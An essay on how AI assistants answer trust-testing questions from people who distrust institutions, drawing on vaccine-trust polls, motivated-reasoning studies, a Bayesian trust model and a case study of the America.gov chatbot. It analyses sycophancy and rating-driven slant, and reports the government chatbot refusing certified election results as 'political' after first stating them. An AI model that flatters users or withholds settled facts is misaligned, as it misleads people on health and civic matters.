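# How AI assistants should answer test questions from people who distrust institutions

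## What a litmus-test question is and who asks one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on nearly any subject, including those on which many people think officials are wrong or lying. Some people ask an assistant one of these questions early on to test whether they can trust it. Suppose a father types that he no longer believes the health agencies and, before asking anything else, wants to know whether vaccines cause autism. The assistant replies that they do not, and that large studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children have found no link. He came for help with his daughter's fever, and he decides whether to ask about it based on that answer.

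The father is asking a litmus-test question, one whose answer the asker uses to judge whether to trust the source on other matters. The name comes from the litmus paper chemists use to test whether a liquid is acidic. He may well care about autism too, but he will also use the reply to decide whether to listen to anything the assistant says about the fever. An assistant could lose his trust by telling him the truth about vaccines, when conceding the point could have kept it.

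### Four reasons to ask the same thing

A question is a litmus test when the person asking it uses the one reply to judge whether the assistant is reliable in general. People can ask the same question for other reasons. A pregnant woman who has read a frightening post may sincerely want information, without judging the assistant by its reply. Another user wants a screenshot to show other people, and hopes for a sentence that looks foolish or partisan out of context. Others have already decided on the answer and want the assistant to agree.

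The assistant usually cannot tell which of these people it is talking to, because it often sees only a line of text with no earlier conversation, and most testers do not announce themselves as the father did. People can also have more than one motive, like a mother who is unsure about the vaccine and is testing the chatbot with the same question. Fitting the reply to a guessed motive is therefore risky. A guarded reply meant for the screenshot hunter doesn't help the pregnant woman, and a soothing yes meant for the person who wants agreement misinforms everyone else who asks the same question. It seems safer to write an answer that would suit all of them.

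There is some evidence that people check chatbots against what they already believe. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), an interview study, one participant found the chat easier to trust when it affirmed what they had already worked out. Agreement can also make people wary. The interviewees in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), who had used a chatbot that gives voting advice, took its recommendations at face value until the researchers reminded them that it could be wrong. They then said it was a warning sign that the chatbot echoed their opinions and never disagreed. These remarks come from a handful of interviews, and neither study set out to recruit people who distrust institutions.

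### Who distrusts whom

A low-trust user is a person who gives little credence to official bodies, experts or established media on the matter at hand. The definition is limited to the matter at hand because hardly anyone distrusts everybody. KFF, a US health-policy research and polling organisation, found in July 2026 that 51% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for reliable health information, while 86% had that much trust in their own doctor. More Republicans trusted the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (64%), than the CDC (49%).

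Since 2020, distrust of the CDC has grown first among Republicans and then among Democrats. According to KFF, 90% of Republicans trusted the agency on the coronavirus in 2020. By September 2023, only 40% trusted it on vaccines, while Democratic trust had barely fallen. After Donald Trump returned to office and Kennedy took over the health department, Democratic trust fell too, to 55% in KFF's January 2026 poll. WYDaily (2025) and Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* reported the KFF results in the 2025 rows below.

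| KFF poll | Subject of the question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | coronavirus | 85% | – | 90% |
| September 2023 | vaccines | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| Spring 2025 | vaccines | 59% | 70% | 51% |
| September 2025 | vaccines | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| January 2026 | vaccines | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| July 2026 | health in general | 51% | 58% | 49% |

The July figure is no recovery, since the question was broader, and KFF itself described trust as steady since January.

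A March 2026 survey of 2,205 adults by the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, and Harvard's school of public health also found that half trusted the CDC, but its results by party were very different from KFF's. Only 34% of Democrats trusted the agency, down from 92% a year earlier, compared with 67% of Republicans. The polls differ by too much for sampling error to explain. KFF asked about reliable information and de Beaumont asked about health recommendations, so a Democrat who thinks the agency's data are sound but its new advice is political could answer the two questions differently. This explanation is a guess, because neither pollster tested it.

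Both pollsters found that trust fell among Democrats, though, so an assistant can't assume that a person who says he distrusts the CDC is a conservative who doubts vaccines. He may equally be a liberal who stopped trusting the agency after it cut the childhood vaccine schedule or changed its page on vaccines and autism. KFF found in January that 80% of Democrats who had heard of the new schedule trusted federal health agencies less because of it.

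In a KFF poll from February and March 2026, 32% of American adults said they had taken health questions to a chatbot in the past year. Of these, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and about one in five said they could not afford a provider. By May, KFF reported, 29% of adults were asking at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted it for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

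Only 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health. The rest can easily check a chatbot by asking it a question they think they already know the answer to. The polls did not measure how many people actually do this, so they show only how many might.

### The uncertain middle

Polling suggests that the typical tester is unsure about the myth rather than convinced of it. In May 2026 KFF asked 2,480 adults whether it was true that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Four per cent said definitely true, 22% probably true, 39% probably false and 33% definitely false. About six in ten therefore chose a "probably" answer, and the split has hardly changed since 2023. The word "proven" may also hide some doubt, because a person who suspects a link but thinks nobody has proved it would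 have to answer "false".

People's views on this are not always consistent. In the same poll, 81% were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children and 26% leaned towards the autism claim, so at least 7% of adults must hold both views. When KFF surveyed parents in 2025, 9% said that the MMR vaccine can cause autism and 48% said they did not know enough to say. In October 2026, KFF found that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children, even though confidence in the long-standing vaccines remained high.

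KFF also grouped adults by their combined answers to four vaccine myths. It found that 8% accepted or leaned towards all four, while 55% rejected or leaned against all four. Another 31% gave mixed answers and were unsure about at least half of the myths. This mixed group included 44% of Republicans, 18% of Democrats, and 45% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine. Those parents could still come to accept or reject the myths, and the assistant's answer presumably matters most for them.

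Belief in the myths is more common among adults who have no health provider they trust to answer their questions, and among those who often consult chatbots about health. KFF found that 39% of adults without a trusted provider leaned towards the autism claim, compared with 24% of those who had one. The share was 35% among people who consulted a chatbot about health at least weekly, compared with 20% among those who never did.

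The link between chatbot use and belief in the myth is a correlation. People may be getting the myth from chatbots, but it is at least as likely that people who doubt their doctors already believe it when they turn to a chatbot. The link held when KFF controlled for age, race, education and party. Those controls don't rule out a general distrust of medicine, which could lead people both to believe the myth and to use chatbots. KFF also suggests that some people without a trusted provider may not trust doctors, though many are uninsured (36%, compared with 7% of people who have one).

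### When distrust is warranted

Some distrust is well founded. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The CDC was running the study by the time a press report brought it to an end.

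In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker tried to measure the effect of that news. They compared older Black men with other groups before and after 1972, and by distance from Tuskegee, because they expected the news to have a stronger effect nearby. Black men nearer the site saw doctors less after the disclosure and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated the loss at up to a year and a half of life expectancy at age 45. Their estimate relies heavily on the distance comparison, so it would also include the effect of anything else that made older Black men near Tuskegee do worse after 1972. Robert Kaestner, in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a critique of their paper, grants that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust of the medical profession among Black people.

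Whatever the right number is, a Black man in Alabama in 1973 was reasoning well if he discounted what public health officers told him. He had learned that they could be dishonest, but this didn't show that any particular statement of theirs was false. A present-day user who cites Tuskegee against the MMR vaccine is in the same position.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which one person gives another, from trustworthiness, which means being competent and honest enough to deserve it. People often trust those who don't deserve it, such as swindlers, or distrust those who do, such as honest officials. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, O'Neill argued that increasing trust is a poor aim in itself. In her view, people should trust only the trustworthy, so an institution that wants trust should first deserve it and then give people evidence they can check.

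Kennedy predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF found that, among adults who had heard of it, 14% trusted federal health agencies more as a result and 53% trusted them less. O'Neill's distinction means that winning the father over doesn't prove the assistant's answer was good, since a false answer might have won him over more easily.

### Four kinds of question

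A trustworthy answer depends on the state of the evidence, which has settled some litmus-test questions but not others. Studies show that vaccines do not cause autism, and vote counts and court rulings show that Joe Biden won the 2020 US election. That evidence stays the same even if an agency rewrites its web page.

On other questions the sceptic is partly right. People who ask whether the COVID-19 vaccines stopped transmission often remember, correctly, that officials promised more than the vaccines delivered. Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still an open question among informed people. The answer to "which party is better?" depends on values as well as facts, so evidence about wages or crime can't settle it without a judgement about what matters most.

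Testers often dispute whether their question is settled or open. Someone who thinks the autism claim is "probably true" sees the matter as open, so an assistant that calls it settled sounds to him as if it is covering something up. But it would be false to call the question open to please him. Officials have made the opposite mistake of calling an open question settled, and they lost some of the public's trust as a result. In a calibrated answer, the stated confidence matches the strength of the evidence, whichever side the evidence favours.

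An assistant can fail to answer well in several ways. Sycophancy is changing the substance of an answer to fit what the user appears to believe or want. According to KFF, a United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that highly agreeable AI systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not they are accurate. Lecturing is adding moral instruction, warnings or appeals to authority that the user did not ask for and the answer does not need. False balance is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Evasion is responding without answering, for instance by only telling the father to ask his doctor. In KFF's May poll, 16% of adults had no doctor or other provider they trusted to answer such a question.

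## Why people judge a source by whether it agrees with them

When the father uses an assistant's answer about autism to decide whether to ask it about a fever, he is treating one statement as evidence of whether the speaker can be trusted. Psychologists have observed people doing this with human experts, and economists have worked out when it is reasonable. Their work helps show how much trust an assistant loses by disagreeing with someone, and whether anything else in its answer can win some of it back.

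### The scientist with two opinions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked a representative sample of about 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading a book on climate change and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Each participant saw the fictional author's photograph, his CV and an extract from the book. The CV listed a doctorate from Harvard, a professorship at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. In one version of the extract, he wrote that humans were warming the planet and that the danger was beyond doubt, and in the other that it was too early to say. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any difference in ratings between the two groups had to come from the author's position.

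They also sorted the participants by values. Hierarchical individualists, in the study's terms, respect rank and authority and dislike interference with business and private choices. They tend to doubt that climate change is a serious risk. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and think society should look after its members, and they tend to worry about the climate.

When the author warned about climate change, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same man called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were less likely than hierarchical individualists to consider him an expert, by more than 50 percentage points in the study's statistical model. The study found the same pattern for fictional authors writing about nuclear waste and concealed handguns, though the gaps on nuclear waste were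 smaller.

This makes it hard to persuade people by citing a consensus. An assistant can tell the father that nearly all scientists reject the autism claim, but he may think that only those who accept it are real scientists. Kahan and colleagues found that people with different values also disagreed about what most experts think.

The participants judged the author only on the subject of his book, but someone who uses a litmus test also applies that judgment to other subjects.

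### Agreement on politics and skill with shapes

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested that further step with politics and a guessing game. Participants recruited from an American online work site looked at coloured shapes and said whether each was a "blap", a made-up category. There was no rule to discover. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four supposed other participants, which were really computer programs. On the shapes, they also saw who was right.

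Each program agreed with the participant on either 80% or 20% of the political statements, and was right about either 80% or 50% of the shapes. After seeing 20 of each program's shape answers, participants rated how good it was at classifying shapes. They then classified 120 new shapes, choosing one of two programs to consult each time, and expected a bonus for doing well. A participant with no preference would have consulted each of the four programs 25% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with small changes.

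| Program | Agreed on politics | Right about shapes | Consulted (first run, second run) | Rated skill out of 100 (first run, second run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 80% | 80% | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 80% | 50% | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Opposed and accurate | 20% | 80% | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 20% | 50% | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

In both runs, participants rated a like-minded program that was guessing as more skilled than an opposed program that was right four times out of five. In the first run, they also consulted the like-minded program more often. That difference was smaller in the second run and could be due to chance, so the evidence that people misjudge skill is stronger than the evidence that they choose the worse adviser.

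Once people had chosen to hear from a program, its accuracy mattered more. When the opposed but accurate program contradicted them, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first run and 52% in the second. When the like-minded guesser contradicted them, they did so 57% and 45% of the time. If this carries over to assistants, the main harm of failing a litmus test may be that the user doesn't come back with more questions, rather than that he ignores the answers he gets.

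The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Marks and colleagues kept only the participants who could correctly say which programs were more like them, 97 of 154 in the first run and 101 of 186 in the second, so they dropped the people who had paid least attention to who agreed with them. The participants also believed the programs were people and had seen each one's opinion on 20 political statements, whereas a user who asks a chatbot a test question may have only one answer to go on.

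### Wishing and inferring

Kahan explains such results by motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, such as one that fits their group. In *Key Insight*, he doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. He instead emphasizes their ties to people who share their values, and treats political outlook as a rough sign of those ties. A man whose friends all distrust the vaccine schedule could lose some of them by defending it, which gives him a reason to find its defenders unconvincing.

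Source-reliability inference is judging how reliable a source is by how well its statements fit what one already believes. People can do this without wanting any particular claim to be true. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper which reports that scientists have produced cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper is poorly informed or has poor judgement. The father reasons the same way when an assistant contradicts him about autism, although he starts from a false belief.

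Both explanations predict what Kahan found. A hierarchical individualist might rate a climate scientist lower because he doesn't want the scientist to be right, or because he sincerely thinks the scientist is wrong and that good scientists are seldom wrong. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the same ambiguity affects the two most common kinds of experiment in the field. In one kind, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. These comparisons isolate motivated reasoning only if the sole relevant difference is how welcome the message is. But the message may also seem more or less plausible to participants given their existing beliefs, and that alone could affect their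 ratings.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument in 2019 about research on climate opinions. They pointed out that people who want only to be accurate will still respond differently to the same evidence if they disagree about which sources are credible. In a 1979 experiment, people on either side of the death penalty debate rated studies that supported their own side as more convincing and better done. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that this result, which psychologists often cite as proof of bias, fits unbiased inference equally well. They also mention a 1993 study in which scientists rated experiments more highly when the results matched their own views.

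Which explanation is right affects how the father might respond to better evidence about the assistant's reliability. That evidence should change his mind about the assistant if he is drawing an inference, but if he is protecting a conclusion he wants, he can find a reason to dismiss it too.

### Experiments that separate them

Some experiments, such as the one in Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), are designed so that motivated reasoning and honest inference should give different results. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes the design. Participants estimate a quantity by giving the figure that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message, which may or may not be true, saying that the truth is above their figure or that it is below. Because they consider the two equally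 likely, a person with no preferred answer would trust either message equally. Participants nevertheless tended to put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although people rarely get political news in such an artificial form.

Little and Nunnari used more natural material. They showed Americans real ballot propositions, with reasons for or against them and endorsements from one party or the other, and varied which came first. Endorsements had no more effect when participants saw them before the reasons than after. The order shouldn't matter to someone who is simply adding up evidence, but seeing an endorsement first should increase its effect if party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons. Participants did rate congenial reasons as more persuasive, and an endorsement from their own party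 moved their votes more than twice as much as a good reason did. But a person who sincerely thinks her party backs better policies would respond in the same way.

In a second study, Little and Nunnari told participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against it. When participants knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how they took in the information. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many believe, and that it may arise mainly when people are arguing.

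If they are right, a user who came to win an argument will be harder to persuade than one who came with a question, and an assistant that argues back could make the user with a question want to win too. That last point is a guess, because the participants wrote their own arguments and nobody argued with them.

Information seems to help even where loyalties are strong. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Ryan McKay found in two large experiments that details about a policy reduced the influence of party endorsements, while thinking harder did not by itself. An assistant would therefore do better to explain the content of the autism studies to the father than to urge him to think critically. It also should not assume that a sceptic who reasons well will only find better excuses. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found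 that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to what unbiased reasoning would have produced. That is a correlation, but it goes against the common idea that intelligence makes political bias worse.

Clear enough evidence can change the opinions of even loyal partisans. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in British government buildings during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after its release. Even among supporters of the governing party, those who answered afterwards rated the government's performance lower. They could watch the video themselves and didn't have to take a journalist's word for what had happened.

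### The inference in numbers

Suppose the father gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that vaccines cause autism, and 0.5 to the assistant being reliable. He thinks a reliable source is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. He also assumes that the assistant's reliability is independent of whether this claim is true, which lets him multiply the probabilities. The assistant then says the claim is false.

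A reliable assistant could have contradicted the father either because the claim was true and the assistant was mistaken (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or because the claim was false and the assistant was right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The father therefore expected a reliable source to contradict him only about a quarter of the time (0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26).

What he should conclude depends on what he thinks an unreliable assistant would be like. If it would answer at random, it would say "false" half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

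- Trust in the assistant: (0.5 × 0.26) ÷ (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13 ÷ 0.38 = 0.34
- Belief in the claim: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.38 = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63

His trust in the assistant falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and his belief in the claim falls from 0.80 to 0.63, because either the assistant or the claim could be wrong.

A low-trust user is more likely to suspect that the assistant is an official mouthpiece, which would say "false" whatever the truth was. On that assumption, an unreliable assistant has a probability of 1 of saying "false", instead of 0.5, and the user's trust falls to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.5) = 0.21. The user's belief in the claim falls only to 0.70, because an unreliable assistant would have denied the claim even if it were true.

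He might instead suspect that the assistant, if unreliable, is a flatterer that always agrees with the user. A flatterer would never have said "false", so the chance of that answer from an unreliable assistant is 0, and his trust rises to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0) = 1. His belief in the claim drops to 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 0.31. The table also shows what would happen if the assistant agreed with him.

| If unreliable, the assistant would | Trust after "false" | Belief in claim after "false" | Trust after "true" | Belief in claim after "true" |
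|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer at random | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| always say "false" (mouthpiece) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| always agree (flatterer) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Agreeing with a user would make the assistant more trusted if the user fears that it speaks for institutions, and less trusted if the user fears that it flatters people. The people who grew wary of a voting-advice chatbot because it never disagreed with them had the second fear. In every case, agreeing leaves the father more convinced of something false.

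In every row, he believes the claim less after the assistant contradicts it. A backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, would occur only if he suspected the assistant of lying and so took its denial as evidence that the claim was true.

The effect on trust depends heavily on the father's starting belief. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.5 expects a reliable source to say "false" half the time, as often as a random one would, so the answer doesn't change her trust in the assistant, though her belief in the claim falls to 0.30. Someone who starts at 0.2 trusts the assistant more after hearing the same answer (0.60). The father and this last person could therefore hear the same answer and diverge in how much they trust its source, as Kahan's readers did, even if neither wanted a particular answer. Most Americans are nearer the middle on the autism question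 than the father is, so a plain "no" should reduce their trust in an assistant less.

### What an admission can do

An assistant can include other things in its answer besides the verdict. Suppose that it says the autism claim is false and also mentions, truthfully, something that health officials got wrong. The father thinks a reliable source would mention such an error with probability 0.6, and a mouthpiece with probability 0.1. Each side of the earlier calculation gets one more factor:

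- Reliable: 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.078
- Mouthpiece: 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Trust in the assistant: 0.078 ÷ (0.078 + 0.05) = 0.61

Trust recovers from 0.21 to 0.61, higher than the 0.50 he started with, without the assistant conceding anything about autism. His belief in the claim falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because he now takes the denial more seriously.

This step needs another independence assumption. Once the father knows what kind of source he is dealing with, its mention of the error must not be evidence about whether vaccines cause autism, and must not depend on what the source says about autism. But he might think that if officials were wrong about one thing, they may be wrong about vaccines too. Suppose this raises his starting belief in the claim from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance that a reliable source would contradict him falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and his trust recovers only to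 0.52. The assistant would have gained credibility, but his belief in the claim would end at 0.69, almost exactly where it would have been without the admission.

Which official error the assistant mentions also matters. Officials admitted long ago that the Tuskegee study was wrong, so a mouthpiece might well mention it. If the father puts that chance at 0.5 instead of 0.1, his trust rises only from 0.21 to 0.24. A recent error that officials would rather not discuss is better evidence, if it is true and relevant to his question. The admission also works partly because the assistant then tells the father he is wrong. A flatterer would list the officials' mistakes but would not contradict him.

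The probabilities in this example are invented, and few people calculate like this. The example shows only which way a reasonable person's judgment should shift and what that depends on. Researchers have run some experiments on whether real people respond to candour this way, using messages about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Why a source might slant its answers

If people trust sources that agree with them, a source that wants to be trusted has a reason to agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro modeled how this affects news companies. In their model, a newspaper reports on a question with two possible answers. A high-quality newspaper always knows the truth and prints it. A normal newspaper gets a tip that is right more often than not, and can print either the tip or its opposite. Readers care only about the truth but can't tell which kind of newspaper they are reading. The newspaper cares only about its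 reputation for quality, because a good reputation brings in money later.

Suppose readers give a claim a probability of 0.8, as the father does, and a normal paper's tips are right 90% of the time. The readers expect a high-quality paper to print "true" 80% of the time and an honest normal paper to print it 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Printing "true" therefore makes a paper look more likely to be high-quality, so a normal paper has an incentive to print it even when its tip is "false".

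If normal papers always printed "true", only a high-quality paper would ever print "false", and readers would think best of a paper that did. In the model, normal papers therefore suppress just enough "false" tips that either report leaves readers with the same opinion of the paper. This happens when normal papers also print "true" 80% of the time. Since 74% of their tips are "true" and 26% are "false", they have to suppress 6 out of every 26 "false" tips, or about 23%.

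In general, if readers give the favoured answer a probability of θ and tips are right with probability π, the share of unwelcome tips that a normal paper suppresses is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) ÷ [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

The formula holds when readers' confidence is at least 0.5 but lower than the accuracy of the tips, and readers never find out the truth. If their confidence is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the share falls to about 5%. The share also approaches zero as the tips become perfectly accurate, because a newspaper that is nearly always right has little to gain by pretending.

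Nobody in this model wants slanted news. When high-quality papers are rare, forcing every paper to print its tips honestly would leave the papers better off and readers no worse off. But a paper can't achieve this by itself, because readers who expected honesty would reward it for slanting.

Gentzkow and Shapiro then suppose that readers sometimes learn the truth later. If a newspaper reported that a false claim was true, those readers can tell it isn't high quality. As the chance of such feedback rises, the newspaper suppresses fewer tips, and once the chance is high enough, it reports honestly. The model therefore predicts little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, where readers soon see the result, and more in reports on foreign wars, tax policy or the science of global warming. Competition can also help, because a rival newspaper may expose the error, but adding newspapers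 with the same owner may change nothing.

Some evidence fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. They found that local sports columnists don't excessively favour the home team in their forecasts, and that television coverage of Bush and Gore before the 2000 election was more even in markets with more competition. Both findings could have other explanations. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer reached the opposite conclusion about competition, using a model in which people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and rival newspapers compete to confirm them. Which model suits chatbots better depends on whether users who like agreement want the truth or the pleasure of being right.

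### How much feedback chatbot users get

On some subjects, users find out quickly whether a chatbot was right. A programmer can run the code it wrote, and a traveller can check at the station whether the train exists. Users can't check the answers to most litmus-test questions this way. The father can't learn whether vaccines cause autism by watching his daughter, and what he sees could easily mislead him, since parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the age when children get the MMR vaccine.

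A low-trust user can check a chatbot's answer against other sources, and asking a second chatbot takes less effort than buying a second newspaper. But readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model accept the truth when it comes out, while this user would have to accept it from agencies, journals and newspapers he already distrusts. If a second chatbot agrees with the first, he may suspect that both are repeating the same official line. Its answer would then add as little as a second newspaper from the same owner.

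A chat is also private. Rivals can read a newspaper and point out its mistakes, but nobody else sees what an assistant told the father unless he shares it. The assistant could also tell him that his doubts are justified and tell a paediatrician the opposite an hour later, while a newspaper usually gives all its readers the same story. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that newspapers can divide up a market, each slanting towards its own readers. A single assistant could do the same by slanting its answers towards each user. Users who rate an answer usually do so straight away, before they can find out whether it was true. A developer that trained its assistant on those ratings would be close to the version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model in which readers get no feedback about the truth, where the slant is greatest.

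More feedback might not stop people from judging a source by whether it agrees with them. Participants in Marks and colleagues' experiment saw who was right after every shape, but still overrated the programs that shared their politics. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets and saw other people's judgements. They gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they agreed with, but barely any for correct judgements they disagreed with. The father may likewise give an assistant little credit for being right about autism, even if he later accepts the answer.

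The most useful feedback is probably feedback that a user can get without trusting anyone new, as the British public could with the Partygate video. For the father, the closest equivalent may be an explanation of how the autism studies worked: how many children the researchers followed, how they compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and what they would have seen if the vaccine did cause autism. He would still have to trust that the researchers reported their data honestly, but he could judge whether the comparison makes sense and check whether the assistant had quoted the numbers correctly.

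## "Who won in 2020?": the US government's chatbot answers, then declines

States counted the votes in the 2020 US presidential election, and some recounted them. The National Archives publishes the official electoral tally, which is 306 for Joe Biden and 232 for Donald Trump. This makes "who won in 2020?" easier to check than the autism question, but people still use it as a litmus test. In September 2026, the US government's chatbot named Biden, refused to say who had won, and then named him again, within two days.

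### Two days in September

Trump launched America.gov on 29 September as a single website for accessing federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the federal General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Its chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok models. For now it only answers questions and links to official pages. According to the site, people will be able to apply for services such as Medicare and passports through it in 2027.

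Reporters immediately asked the chatbot about things Trump had said. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reports that it told them Biden won in 2020 and cited the National Archives tally. When the Associated Press (AP) asked about fraud, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome, though isolated election crimes had occurred and led to prosecutions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). The news site Axios got similar results. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted Trump about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, which Trump had spent years disputing.

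The refusals started that same day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot told the AP that it couldn't answer "political questions", including those about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, a newsletter article critical of Trump, that the chatbot also stopped answering a question about grocery prices. By the evening it was answering such questions again, but the next morning it was refusing some users.

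| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Who won in 2020? | Biden, 306 to 232 | Katz |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | The 2020 election | Refused | Weissert |
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | They have not fallen sharply | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refused | Lotz |
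| 30 September, a user in Arkansas | Who won in 2020? | Biden, 306 to 232 | Lotz |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

The wording of a question sometimes changed the chatbot's response. A user in Florida got different responses when asking who won the election and who won according to federal sources. But mentioning official sources didn't always help. The chatbot refused to tell Lotz what government documents contain about 6 January.

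News reports also disagree about inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) cites a 30 September post by CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, who wrote that the chatbot no longer answered a question about Trump's inflation claims. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a news agency story, says the chatbot was still rejecting the "worst inflation ever" claim that day. Both could be right, since the chatbot was giving different people different answers.

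### Why the answers changed

Nobody outside the government knows why this happened. Lotz asked technology experts, who offered several explanations. Somebody may have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, said the chatbot's guardrails could be shaping its output to suit the president or his party, but it could also be a matter of probability.

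David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, described how chance could produce the same pattern. Language models generate text partly at random. If a model is told to avoid politics and a factual question is borderline political, it may answer one time and refuse the next. Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently, and that some replies could be copies of earlier ones. America.gov may reuse an answer for up to two hours, according to the site.

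Chance alone doesn't seem to explain the first day, when several news organisations got direct answers early on and refusals then appeared on several subjects. But the reporters tried each question only a few times, so this is weak evidence. Stored answers could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, though the chatbot must have generated both at some point. A deliberate ban would explain the refusals, but not why the answers came back on both days, unless staff kept adjusting the instructions.

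The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot would not share its instructions. The White House said that America.gov would be updated to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", which doesn't explain the refusals. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) quotes an official who also told Dale that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election".

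### The case for declining

A public service has decent reasons to decline this question. America.gov is meant to help everyone with Medicare and passports, including people who think the 2020 election was stolen, and some of them may leave if its first reply tells them they are wrong. A company that sells an assistant to supporters of both parties has a similar worry. The president also oversees the government's chatbot and has a personal stake in the question. If his staff can decide what it says about 2020, a firm rule against discussing elections might at least stop them from making it say that Trump won.

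People accept this kind of refusal from human public servants. If someone asks a passport clerk who won in 2020 and he says he only deals with passports, few people would suspect him of hiding the result.

America.gov was meant to answer a much wider range of questions than the clerk. "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information," it told Lotz, and added that this excluded election results. But certified election results are official information, and the chatbot had been quoting them from the National Archives the day before. It now classed them as "political commentary", which treated a recorded fact as an opinion about the parties. A user could reasonably conclude from the refusal that the result is still in dispute, so it has some of the effect of false balance.

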